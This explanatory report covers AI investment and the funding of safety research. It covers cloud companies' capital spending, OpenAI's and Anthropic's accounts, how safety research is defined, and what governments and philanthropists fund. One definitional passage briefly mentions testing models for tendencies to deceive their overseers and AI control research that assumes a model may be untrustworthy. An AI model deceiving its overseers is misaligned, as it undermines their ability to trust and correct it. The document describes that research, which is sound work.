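# AI Investment and the Funding of Safety Research

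## What counts as AI investment, and what counts as safety research?

Artificial intelligence attracts more private money than almost any other technology, and a small part of that money pays for safety research, which is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Most spending on AI comes from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft and from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Together these companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while governments budget tens of millions for the bodies that study the risks. Proposals to raise spending on safety research range from tax credits to levies, which are compulsory charges on an industry that fund a stated purpose. All of these proposals need some measure of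 what companies already spend, which is hard to get because journalists use "AI investment" for several different things and researchers disagree about which work counts as safety research.

### The kinds of money

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Cloud companies do most of this spending, then rent out the compute (the processing power for training, studying and running AI models) to many customers, only some of which are frontier developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Treating total spending on data-center construction as the cost of building frontier models overstates that cost several times over.

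A developer's own spending falls under research and development or running costs. Research and development covers researchers' salaries, data, and the compute for experiments and training. Running costs include the compute that answers users' questions (inference), sales, and administration. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the breakdown from OpenAI's audited accounts: $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for serving customers, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration. Compute is included in more than one of these categories, with $10.59 billion in payments to Microsoft under research and development and about $6 billion under the cost of serving customers. Figures for compute and research therefore overlap, and adding them would count some spending twice.

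The money a company raises can differ widely from what it spends. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in 2026, more than three times what it had spent in all of 2025. The $852 billion valuation in the same headlines is the price of the new shares applied to the whole company, not a sum that anyone paid. A company can also hold the money it raises for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it, because customers' payments covered most of its costs. Some share sales bring a developer no money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, the company receives no proceeds from the shares that existing holders sell in the offering.

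Loans can also make a company's net loss a misleading measure of its AI spending. AI companies have borrowed heavily through notes that lenders can later exchange for shares, and when the shares rise in value, accounting rules require the company to record a loss on the notes. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters' account of a draft filing, attributes about $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025 to such a charge. The operating loss was $8.06 billion. The distortion grew in the first half of 2026, when the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so operating expenses were about $17 billion, and a reader who treats the net loss as money spent on AI overstates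 the spending almost fivefold.

The largest figures are commitments to future spending. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure, some running for as long as 20 years. Dina's figure from the earlier draft was $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of usage. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because the writers include different items. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic, and adding those to her range gives $788 billion to $813 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion.

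### Following one dollar

Suppose Amazon pays a dollar for new Anthropic shares. Newspapers report the dollar as investment in an AI company. Anthropic then pays it back to Amazon for time on Amazon's Trainium chips and records it as a compute expense. Amazon reports the dollar it spent on the chips and the building that houses them as capital expenditure. Someone who adds up the three reports gets three dollars of AI investment, although the world has gained only one dollar's worth of chips. The example is simplified, but money does circulate between AI companies and their investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and as Forlini notes, they also supply its compute, buy its products and compete with it.

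An AI developer's spending on chips is capital expenditure if it buys them and a rental cost if it rents them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024, so its compute was a rental cost, and the chips' owner made the capital expenditure. Developers have since begun to move closer to ownership. Anthropic now leases whole data centers through partners, with up to $42 billion of financing from the chip company Broadcom.

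According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI spent about 56 cents of each dollar of its 2025 spending on research and development, 22 cents on serving customers, 17 cents on sales and marketing, and 5 cents on administration. Roughly half of each dollar went to Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, including 31 cents classed as research.

Only a small part of research money pays for final training runs, the ones that produce named models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much computation three developers' released models had needed, converted that into dollars using assumed chip prices and efficiency, and compared the result with each company's spending on research compute. Final training runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. These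 estimates are very uncertain, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one family of models is left out. Still, most of the money at all three companies went to smaller experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. If OpenAI's share was the same in 2025, about three cents of the original dollar paid for final training runs.

A developer's safety experiments would also fall within that large remainder. The published accounts don't list them separately, so an outsider cannot find a safety budget in a financial statement and has to decide, project by project, what to count.

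### What safety research includes

Alignment research looks for ways to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, including on tasks too hard for people to check. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn why it gives the answers it does. Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving its overseers. Research on misuse protection looks for safeguards that still work when users try to get around them. Researchers in AI control, a newer branch, assume that a model may be untrustworthy and study how to get useful work out of it anyway, using monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage it could do.

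Capabilities research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Product moderation enforces a company's rules day to day by reviewing reported conversations, blocking accounts and updating filters. Legal compliance consists of the procedures and documents that the law requires. Moderation and compliance can both reduce harm, but neither is research unless it produces knowledge new to the company. Some projects fit two descriptions. A test for dangerous abilities is still research when a regulator requires it, and a moderation team that invents a better way to detect misuse has done safety research.

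### Why researchers dispute the boundary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the classic hard case to classify. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers have people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model over many rounds so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

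Researchers at OpenAI took up the method in 2017 as alignment work. They wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They saw it as a base for more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone. The method also made models responsive, polite and willing to follow instructions, which made them sellable. Investment surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the method, in November 2022.

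Alignment researchers disagree about how much credit or blame the method deserves for that rush. Critics say it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and so sped up capabilities progress, and some add that it can hide a model's faults without fixing them. Defenders answer that companies would have developed the method eventually, that training on well-written sample dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that much of ChatGPT's success came from its free, simple chat page. They also argue that nobody could have tested harder alignment proposals without first getting the basic one to work. Either side would struggle to prove its case, because no one can observe what would have happened without the method.

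For someone counting money, though, when the work was done matters more than the verdict, because the same technique can reasonably count as safety research in one decade and as product development in the next. In 2017 the work was exploratory, and no company had a chatbot business that depended on it. Today every developer with a chatbot has a commercial reason to refine it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, classes the method and its descendants as marginal improvements to established techniques, distinct from the exploratory research that he thinks the field lacks.

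Trout argues more broadly that safety is hard to separate from product quality. Chatbots that invent facts cause accidents and put off customers, so a developer that solved the problem would have a product that was both safer and more appealing. Defining safety research by its purpose ("research meant to prevent serious harm") helps little here, because a company can have both purposes and will mention whichever is more useful to it at the time.

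Some researchers therefore prefer to judge work by its effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes asking whether a piece of work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. For example, a change that halves the number of dangerous requests a model complies with, and leaves its other abilities alone, improves that balance. If the change also makes the model much better at writing software, including malicious software, its overall effect on safety is unclear. *Safetywashing* (2024) adds a statistical check of how closely scores on a safety test follow scores for general ability across many models. If they rise together, a better safety score may only show that a model is more capable, and the paper asks developers not to claim safety progress on that basis.

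The check is useful but strict. It would exclude work on preventing models from inventing facts if they did so less as they improved, even though fewer invented facts means fewer people harmed. It would also have been hard to apply to the human-feedback research of 2017, whose value for safety lay largely in what others might build on it later.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees in its safety department. The narrow count includes only research that reduces serious risks by more than a general gain in ability would. The broad count includes everything the department does. *Safetywashing* criticizes this habit of treating whatever a safety team releases as safety work by default.

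| Work | Staff | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and deception | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Human-feedback training for the next chatbot | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Moderation and filters | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Documents for regulators | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 100 |

The company's count of 100 safety staff and a critic's count of 30 can both be accurate. The gap could be wider in dollars, because training a commercial model on human feedback uses a lot of compute, which the company may charge to the safety department. The narrow count probably leaves out some valuable work, but it is the better guide to where outside money is needed, because the company would pay for most of the other 70 jobs anyway to sell its product and obey the law.

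Definitions also affect survey answers, so a poll on "safety funding" is hard to interpret without the wording of the question. Trout cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70% wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. The survey used two wordings, one of which included biased AI decisions among its examples of the problems that safety research addresses. The total wanting higher priority hardly changed between the wordings, but fewer people chose "much more" when bias was included. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected, though it may only mean that the respondents care less about bias.

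### Economic terms

Arguments about who should pay for safety research often use two terms from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. For example, if criminals use a company's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer and the company may lose nothing. A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to people who did not pay for it, as when one developer publishes a way to detect deception in models and its rivals adopt it for free.

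Additionality is the spending a policy causes that would not have happened without it. If a company planned to spend $10 million on interpretability and spends $11 million once it can claim a tax credit, the additional spending is $1 million, even if the credit cost the treasury $3 million. Crowding out is the fall in one funder's spending because another funder has stepped in. If a government gives a university laboratory $5 million and a foundation withdraws $3 million in response, the laboratory gains only $2 million.

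Relabeling means reporting existing work under a new name to qualify for a benefit or meet a requirement. The company in the table would be relabeling if it claimed a safety tax credit for the 30 people who tune its chatbot. An auditor can find crowding out by comparing funders' budgets before and after a grant. But relabeling raises the reported budget, so the auditor has to examine the work itself and compare it with a definition of safety research.

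Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money a field can spend before results per dollar fall sharply. If donors doubled the budget for AI control in one year but the number of people able to supervise the research stayed the same, much of the increase would probably go to higher salaries and weaker projects.

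## Who pays for frontier AI, and how concentrated is the money?

Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, pay for most of the data centers and chips behind frontier AI. Their combined capital expenditure passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to industry analyst Fitzgerald's tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year. Independent developers spend far less. OpenAI's costs for all of 2025 were about $34 billion, slightly less than Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

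### The four largest spenders

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies' own disclosures support these figures. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's earnings release put its purchases of property and equipment at $51.355 billion. *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) cites Meta's financial report for the $34.91 billion figure. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the $45.2 billion figure, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*).

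Amazon (2026) reported that its operations generated $168.3 billion of cash in the 12 months to September, and that its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion. It must therefore have spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, which fits a forecast of $220 billion for the calendar year.

The four companies' quarterly total exceeds $210 billion only if it includes Amazon's finance leases, contracts under which a company in effect buys an asset by renting it. Fitzgerald includes them. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, puts Amazon's capital expenditure at $75.9 billion, which lowers the total to about $207 billion. Meta (2026) counts the principal it repays on finance leases as capital expenditure, so a total that leaves out Amazon's leases mixes two definitions.

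The spending forecasts rose during the year. In January, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, Alphabet at least $175 billion and Meta at least $115 billion. Of the four companies, only Microsoft has cut its forecast since July, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering data-center capacity. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

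Some of this money has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) noted in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%, of the company's third-quarter spending. Alphabet's spending is closer to being purely for AI. Its management described the vast majority as technical infrastructure to support its AI investments.

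### Where the cash comes from

Until recently, the four companies could pay for all of this from their older businesses. Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter, so advertisers on Facebook and Instagram have in effect been paying for Meta's data centers. Alphabet has similarly relied on Search and YouTube, and Amazon on its retail and cloud businesses.

Some of these companies now spend more cash than their operations generate. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter equaled 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo, and the company raised $28.7 billion by issuing notes and $12.4 billion by selling new shares. It bought back no stock. Amazon and Meta also spent more than they took in during the quarter. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow over the latest 12 months at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.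 Microsoft is still in a more comfortable position. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders during the quarter through dividends and share purchases, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release.

Lenders and new shareholders therefore pay for a growing part of the build-out, and they have begun to worry about it. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published its results, partly because of the cash it was spending on AI, and that Alphabet's stock fell sharply the day after its own report. Neither company lowered its spending forecast.

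### How large a share the four companies hold

The market-research firm TrendForce forecasts capital expenditure for nine cloud companies: the same four, plus Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), TrendForce predicted in October that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, a further rise of 60%.

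The midpoint of the four companies' guidance is $730 billion, about 76% of the $957 billion total for all nine companies. Using either end of the guidance range changes that share by only one percentage point. Amazon alone accounts for 23%. The other five companies would spend the remaining $227 billion, an average of about $45 billion each for the year, which is what Microsoft spent in one quarter.

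The calculation divides one source's number by another's, and TrendForce may define capital expenditure differently from the companies. The forecasts for 2027 give some reason to suspect this. If the four companies spend Fitzgerald's trillion dollars and the nine spend TrendForce's $1.5 trillion, the four's share falls to about two-thirds, and the other five more than double their spending in a year. That could happen, but the two forecasters may be counting different things, and Fitzgerald's trillion is a round number. The group of nine also leaves out smaller cloud companies and governments, so the four companies' share of the world's spending must be lower than their share of the group's. The total also includes spending on warehouses and satellites. The 76% figure is best read as a rough measure of who controls the money for large-scale computing, of which frontier AI is the fastest-growing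 part.

Rising prices complicate comparisons of spending over time, because a company can spend 50% more on equipment and get far less than 50% more machines. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by about 92%, from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number of servers shipped grows by only about 36%. Average revenue per server would therefore rise by roughly 41%. Part of that increase comes from customers moving to more powerful systems that fill a whole rack, and the rest comes from shortages, mainly of memory chips.

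### What the developers raise and spend

Alphabet and Meta develop frontier models and can pay for them out of their advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund their work, so they depend on customers and outside investors.

OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of 2026 would have covered less than eight weeks of the four big companies' capital expenditure at their third-quarter pace. The audited accounts that Zitron published put a rough upper limit on what OpenAI pays its researchers. Microsoft received $10.6 billion of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending, which left at most $8.6 billion for research staff, data and all other suppliers combined. Even if all of the remainder went to staff, OpenAI would have spent more on research compute.

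Anthropic's filings show that revenue from customers covered about 96% of its operating expenses in the first half of 2026. Compute made up slightly more than half of those expenses. When Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026, it still held most of the money it had raised in earlier rounds, so judging by operating results alone, it had little need for more.

Anthropic's commitments better explain why it needs investors' money. The total Forlini reported, more than $540 billion, equals about 30 years of compute at the rate Anthropic was paying in the first half of 2026. Some of the contracts run for 20 years, but the company can meet its commitments comfortably only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Investors' money is partly a reserve in case it doesn't. Suppliers who must build data centers before they receive any rent have good reason to want Anthropic to have that reserve.

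xAI, which develops the Grok models, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX and no longer has to raise money on its own. Amazon lists Grok among the models it offers under the name SpaceXAI. Because of SpaceX's deals with Anthropic, the owner of one frontier developer also expects to earn a large income from a competitor.

### Why a few companies hold most of the money

A developer pays for research and training before it sells anything, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Suppose two developers each spend $19 billion a year on research, and one has 100 million paying customers while the other has 10 million. The first must recover $190 a year from each customer, and the second $1,900. The smaller company can charge more, spend less on research and fall behind, or look for investors who will cover the difference in the hope that it catches up, though few can cover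 that much.

A shortage of equipment adds to the advantage of rich companies. TrendForce attributes part of the rise in spending to advance payments that secure supplies, and a company with little cash can't pay for servers long before they earn anything. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that even Alphabet was renting outside cloud capacity, at a higher cost than its own, because it could not build fast enough. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year at that rate, and that customers use the capacity almost as soon as it is ready. A new developer has to compete for that capacity with customers who signed contracts years earlier.

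Cloud companies also own shares in the developers they supply, which gives them a reason to favor developers that are already large. Amazon reported that $9.5 billion of its pre-tax profit in the third quarter of 2025 came from gains on its investments in Anthropic. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the same quarter and increased it by $0.2 billion a year later. When a developer signs a larger compute contract with a cloud company that has invested in it, the cloud company gains business, and its stake also becomes more valuable if the developer grows as a result. If the developer fails, the cloud company would be left with both unused data centers and worthless shares.

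These relationships are not exclusive, which weakens the argument that each cloud company has captured a developer. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, yet OpenAI signed a new agreement with AWS in 2026, and Amazon sells access to OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's. OpenAI can use competition between suppliers to seek better terms, but it still chooses mostly among the same few companies.

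### How contracts fix spending in advance

By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is between four and five times its planned capital expenditure for the year, though the total includes electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet begun. It had provided another $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, under which it pays if the tenants fail to.

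Microsoft reports $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue that it has not yet earned. AWS has a similar backlog of $578 billion, and Alphabet has one of $568 billion. The total, about $1.8 trillion, includes ordinary cloud services and office software as well as AI. It also overlaps with the developers' commitments, because Amazon's backlog includes Anthropic's obligations to Amazon.

Each contract leads to others. A developer agrees to rent compute for several years and cannot cancel most of the agreement. The cloud company, now confident of the income, orders chips and leases a building. The building's owner borrows against the lease, and the power company may build a line to the site. Meta has committed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and to pay rent on them starting in 2028 and 2029. If Meta lost interest in AI next year, it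 would still owe both.

The equipment also stays in use for years. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centers, whose parts last seven to 40 years. Roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure went on shorter-lived assets, mainly processors. A government that wanted companies to spend less on compute could therefore affect new orders quite soon, but the chips from 2026 would remain in use into the early 2030s.

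Developers can redirect some of this money without waiting years, because a compute contract fixes how much they pay but not what they run. If Anthropic gave its safety researchers another tenth of the compute it rents, it would owe its suppliers the same amount but have less compute for other uses, such as training experiments or answering paying customers. Moving compute between teams is much easier than turning a half-built data center into salaries for university researchers, and proposals to raise safety spending differ in which of the two they would require.

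Companies can also renegotiate their contracts when they have to. Alphabet's guarantees exist because some tenants may be unable to pay, and a fall in demand would force lenders, landlords and cloud companies to accept less than the contracts promise. But there would then be less money, and no one would have to spend what remained on safety.

### The evidence against lasting concentration

Running a given model is getting cheaper, which should help smaller companies. Meta's management expects to make its Muse AI, which currently takes a lot of compute, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That forecast comes from a company that needs to justify its spending, but Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs many developers' models for business customers, also appears to be getting cheaper. The largest US companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, while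 the total amount of text its models processed grew nearly 17-fold. Dividing spending by text gives only a crude estimate, because the two figures cover different groups of customers, but it suggests that the price per unit of text fell by more than half.

According to the same figures, cheaper AI has not yet reduced total spending because customers responded to lower prices by using so much more that their bills still rose several times over. Lower running costs also do little to reduce the cost of research, which a developer must pay again for each new generation of models.

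Open-weight models are a more direct challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic, because anyone with enough hardware can download and run them without paying the developer. Bedrock now offers models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese companies known for open-weight releases. Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years, according to 鲍, and thinks most businesses will use several. Amazon would benefit from such a market, because it sells access to all of them and would be less exposed to any one developer's prices. His prediction is still plausible, since Bedrock already offers models from at least five developers.

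More competition among developers would not necessarily spread out the money for data centers. A business that switches from Claude to an open-weight model on Bedrock stops paying Anthropic but keeps paying Amazon. It could run the model on its own servers, but it would have to buy them in the same tight market. Competition in chips has a similar limit so far, because two of the four largest spenders are becoming the alternatives to the established chip makers. Alphabet has begun selling its own AI chips as complete systems, and Amazon intends to offer its Trainium chips outside its data centers by the end of 2027.

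## Who pays for safety research, and how large is the gap?

Most AI safety funding with a publicly known source comes from philanthropists. They expect to give between $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion in 2026, while the British and American governments together budget less than $100 million for their AI institutes. AI companies also do safety research, but their accounts don't show what it costs. Spending on AI in 2026 is from about 10 times to more than 70,000 times spending on safety, depending on which sums are compared.

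### Government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, advises policymakers and pays for outside research. The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and plans £60 million (about $78 million at $1.30 to the pound) in each of the four years to 2029/30. The department intends the money "to maintain current operations", but inflation will reduce what a fixed £60 million buys. DSIT says it will move money between programs as needs change, so the institute's budget could rise or fall.

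The AI Security Institute's £240 million over those four years is about 0.4% of the department's research budget. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the country's main public research funder has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over a similar period, nearly seven times as much. Only part of the institute's budget is research money. It reports more than £15 million in grant funding, and it also pays for testing, briefings and in-house researchers.

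The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026 and allowed up to $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* noted that the center had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. The Washington think tank IFP puts the center's working budget at about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

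For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked Congress for $27 million for the center, an increase of $16 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* allocates about $11 million of the increase to rapid testing of new models and $5 million to research and published evaluations. The center would gain 34 positions and publish eight test reports in 2027 instead of four. This was the only program increase in the request, which would cut NIST's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

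Some of that work falls outside safety research. Besides testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, the center would measure how capable Chinese models are and promote AI that protects "free speech and American values".

Congress has not settled how much to give the center. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would only permit this spending, and Congress would have to pass a separate appropriation to provide the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman supported some increase. At a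 hearing in July, Obernolte repeated that the right figure was close to $100 million, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the center could use more.

In late November, negotiators had not agreed on funding levels for 2027, and a stopgap law was funding the government until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Gates and Szakal (2026) reported in *NIST Budget Update* that House appropriators had proposed $725 million for NIST's laboratory programs, slightly less than the White House wanted. That total doesn't show how much the center would get.

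IFP estimated the cost of the center's existing assignments by pricing the staff, computing and contracts for each. A minimal center, able to run basic tests and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, almost exactly what the White House requested. One that could carry out everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. IFP assumed that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Pay may be the harder problem, since NIST's request budgets salaries of $144,000 to $169,000 for scientists and engineers, and Kratsios told the House committee that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

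IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget. That looks too high. The British government spends about £1.3 trillion a year and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so a matching share would be closer to $350 million. Even the lower figure is 35 times what Congress gave the center in 2026.

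Other governments have smaller or less comparable programs. Canada's 2024 budget promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. The European Union's AI Office has safety experts, but much of its work is enforcing the EU's AI Act. Governments also fund safety research through ordinary science agencies. One American program, AI Forge, offers universities about $1.5 million per project to study interpretability, control and related subjects. The budgets of the British and American institutes therefore understate government spending, though they are the clearest figures available.

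Both governments put far more money into using AI than into studying its risks. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a pledge 500 times the center's annual appropriation. The center's 2027 request would barely change that ratio.

### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest grantmaker in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Separately, it had committed more than $150 million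 to biosecurity in 2026 by the time of the announcement in September.

A few very large grants explain part of the increase. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made in its work on catastrophic risks were made in 2026.

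These are commitments, and some cover several years of work. Redwood Research, which studies AI control, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $58 million a year. If many of the other large grants also run for two or three years, recipients will spend well under $1 billion of the 2026 money in 2026.

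Part of the billion also pays for work other than safety research. Field-building includes training courses, career advice, events and media, which may produce researchers later but produce no findings. The money also funds Epoch AI, which mostly measures the industry's progress. A strict count of safety research would leave out a good part of the billion, but Coefficient Giving's published totals don't list this other spending separately.

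Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders with their expected giving for the year. These figures total about $1.85 billion, but that total counts some money twice. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, makes small grants partly with Coefficient Giving's money. Lightcone Commons pools contributions from several donors, including Moskovitz and a fund whose successor is listed separately. Manifund passes on grants from another fund on the list.

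The table below leaves out those three organizations and the small Transformative AI Fund. It also includes only Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because Moskovitz paid for nearly half of the fund's main 2026 round and Coefficient Giving may already have counted that money. These exclusions probably remove some money that was not double-counted, but they come to only $98 million, about 5% of the total.

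| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 | Cautious figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 351 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit's own funds | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | not published | 100 | 60 |
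| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn (his share only) | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Investor Jan Beckers | not published | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 501 | 1,754 | 1,339 |

The last two columns differ because of forecasts that may not come true. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down, so the cautious column repeats its 2025 figure. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, but its focus areas also include animal welfare. Astralis had raised about $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million. For the OpenAI Foundation, the cautious figure is the sum of the grants it was finalizing in June, though it had not published a list of recipients by November. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is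 also a forecast, but it was made after two-thirds of the year had passed.

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, while Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The lists are also incomplete, since they still omitted the $160 million grant to Resolution months after it was announced. The table uses Coefficient Giving's figure because its definition is more useful.

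This money is even more concentrated than the spending on data centers. Coefficient Giving accounts for 57% of the expected total and 75% of the cautious one, while Amazon, the largest spender among the nine big cloud companies, accounts for about 23% of their capital expenditure. Organizations that Coefficient Giving turns down can apply elsewhere, but Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. If he and Tuna lost interest, or lost much of their fortune, no other donor in the table is currently large enough to replace them.

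### What companies disclose

Neither OpenAI's audited accounts nor the financial results in Anthropic's share-offering documents separate safety research from other research. Investors can learn what Anthropic pays for compute, but not how much of that compute goes to alignment.

AI companies' undisclosed spending on safety research could exceed all the outside money combined. If 2% of OpenAI's $19.2 billion research and development spending in 2025 went to safety research, the company alone spent more than Coefficient Giving committed that year. At 10%, it would have spent $1.9 billion, more than all the philanthropists in the table expect to give in 2026. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, a tenth of its compute would cost about $1.8 billion a year. These percentages are illustrations, and the true shares could be higher or lower.

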